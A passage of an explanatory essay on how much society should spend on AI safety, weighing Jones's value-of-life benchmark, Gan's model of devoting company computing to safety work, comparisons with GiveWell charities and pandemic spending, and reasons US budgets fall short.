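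The public doesn't have to accept the experts' number either. If a legislature in a democracy taxed people on the basis of a 5% risk when most of them believed the risk was much smaller, it would have trouble keeping the tax. The probability that matters for the benchmark therefore depends as much on persuasion as on evidence.

### Would more money buy more safety?

One percent of American GDP is over $310 billion a year, more than the federal government spends on all research and development. AI safety is a small field and couldn't absorb that much money quickly without funding a lot of bad research. Jones varies his assumption about how effective the spending would be, and his paper doesn't list projects the money would fund.

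The objection is weaker if spending includes forgone income. The 4% of GDP that the US gave up in the pandemic was mostly lost business, and a society could similarly forgo income for AI safety by delaying useful systems, which requires no new researchers. Jones suggests taxing the chips that run AI, which would fund safety research and presumably also slow development a little.

Gan's model gives some idea of how a company could reduce the risk of catastrophe by using its computing power for safety work, though only in a scenario where the risk is very high. If the company puts 5% of its computing into safety throughout, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Raising the share to 14.8% by taking computing from customers lowers the chance to 58%, and customers lose about two months' worth of the computing services they would otherwise have received during the dangerous period. Moving most of the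 safety work to the start lowers the risk further, to 51%, because early knowledge protects people for longer. Gan describes the numbers as a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk. They can't be evidence that safety research works, because the model assumes it does.

More money could do harm, because safety research can also make models more capable. In Gan's model, this overlap makes it much harder to choose a good budget in advance. Someone who believes that most of what companies call safety is product development could reasonably oppose giving them a larger safety budget.

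### Do other dangers have a better claim?

A comment on the online post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, written with the help of AI, raises a different objection. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates programs in poor countries, save a life for about $5,000. That is 2,000 times cheaper than the $10 million in Jones's calculation, and the lives saved are much less speculative.

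Per life saved, $10 million is the most a program should cost, while $5,000 is what a very good one does cost. A fair comparison would use the actual cost of reducing the risk from AI. To match the charities, a $10 billion program would have to save two million expected lives, which means lowering the risk of human extinction by about one in 4,000. Some people who work on AI safety would call that easy and others would call it unrealistic, and nobody has data to settle the disagreement.

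This comparison should be decisive for a donor who cares equally about everyone, but it matters less to an American taxpayer. Jones asks what Americans would pay to protect themselves, and governments already spend far more to save a citizen than a foreigner.

The same reasoning could also justify budgets for other catastrophes. Jones says his framework would apply to asteroids and climate change, but he expects the other risks to be too small to change his results for AI much. Pandemics are a harder case, because one has just happened and remedies such as vaccines have a better record than remedies for AI risk. A government with an extra billion dollars might well get more safety by spending it on pandemic remedies, at least until somebody can show what the same money would do for AI risk.

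### Why budgets fall so far short

At $10 million a life, a person would pay three cents a year to avoid a three-in-a-billion risk of death. The American budget is so far below the benchmark that no plausible value of a life would close the gap. The gap has several possible explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that people dismiss the danger.

Disbelief is one possible explanation, but people would have to dismiss the risk almost entirely, because someone who put it at a tenth of Jones's figure would still value removing it at $500 a year. People may find it easier to doubt that the spending would reduce the risk. A voter who thinks AI could kill everyone, but that a testing institute would make no difference, has no reason to fund the institute.

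Free riding explains small donations better than small government budgets, though governments can still wait for one another to act. If they do, the largest country should have the least reason to wait, because the largest share of the benefit goes to its own people. Yet on the figures above, Britain, with a fifth of the US population, spends about 40 times as much per head. Differences in governments' attitudes to regulation probably matter more here than free riding.

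People may also be willing to pay but trust nobody with the money. The polls found little trust in AI companies' leaders or in either party on AI, so someone willing to give $500 would have few obvious recipients. In the US, at least, nobody has asked voters for the money, since Congress has never added a visible charge for AI safety to tax bills. The small budget therefore reflects what officials chose to request and approve, and households have had no chance to refuse a larger one.
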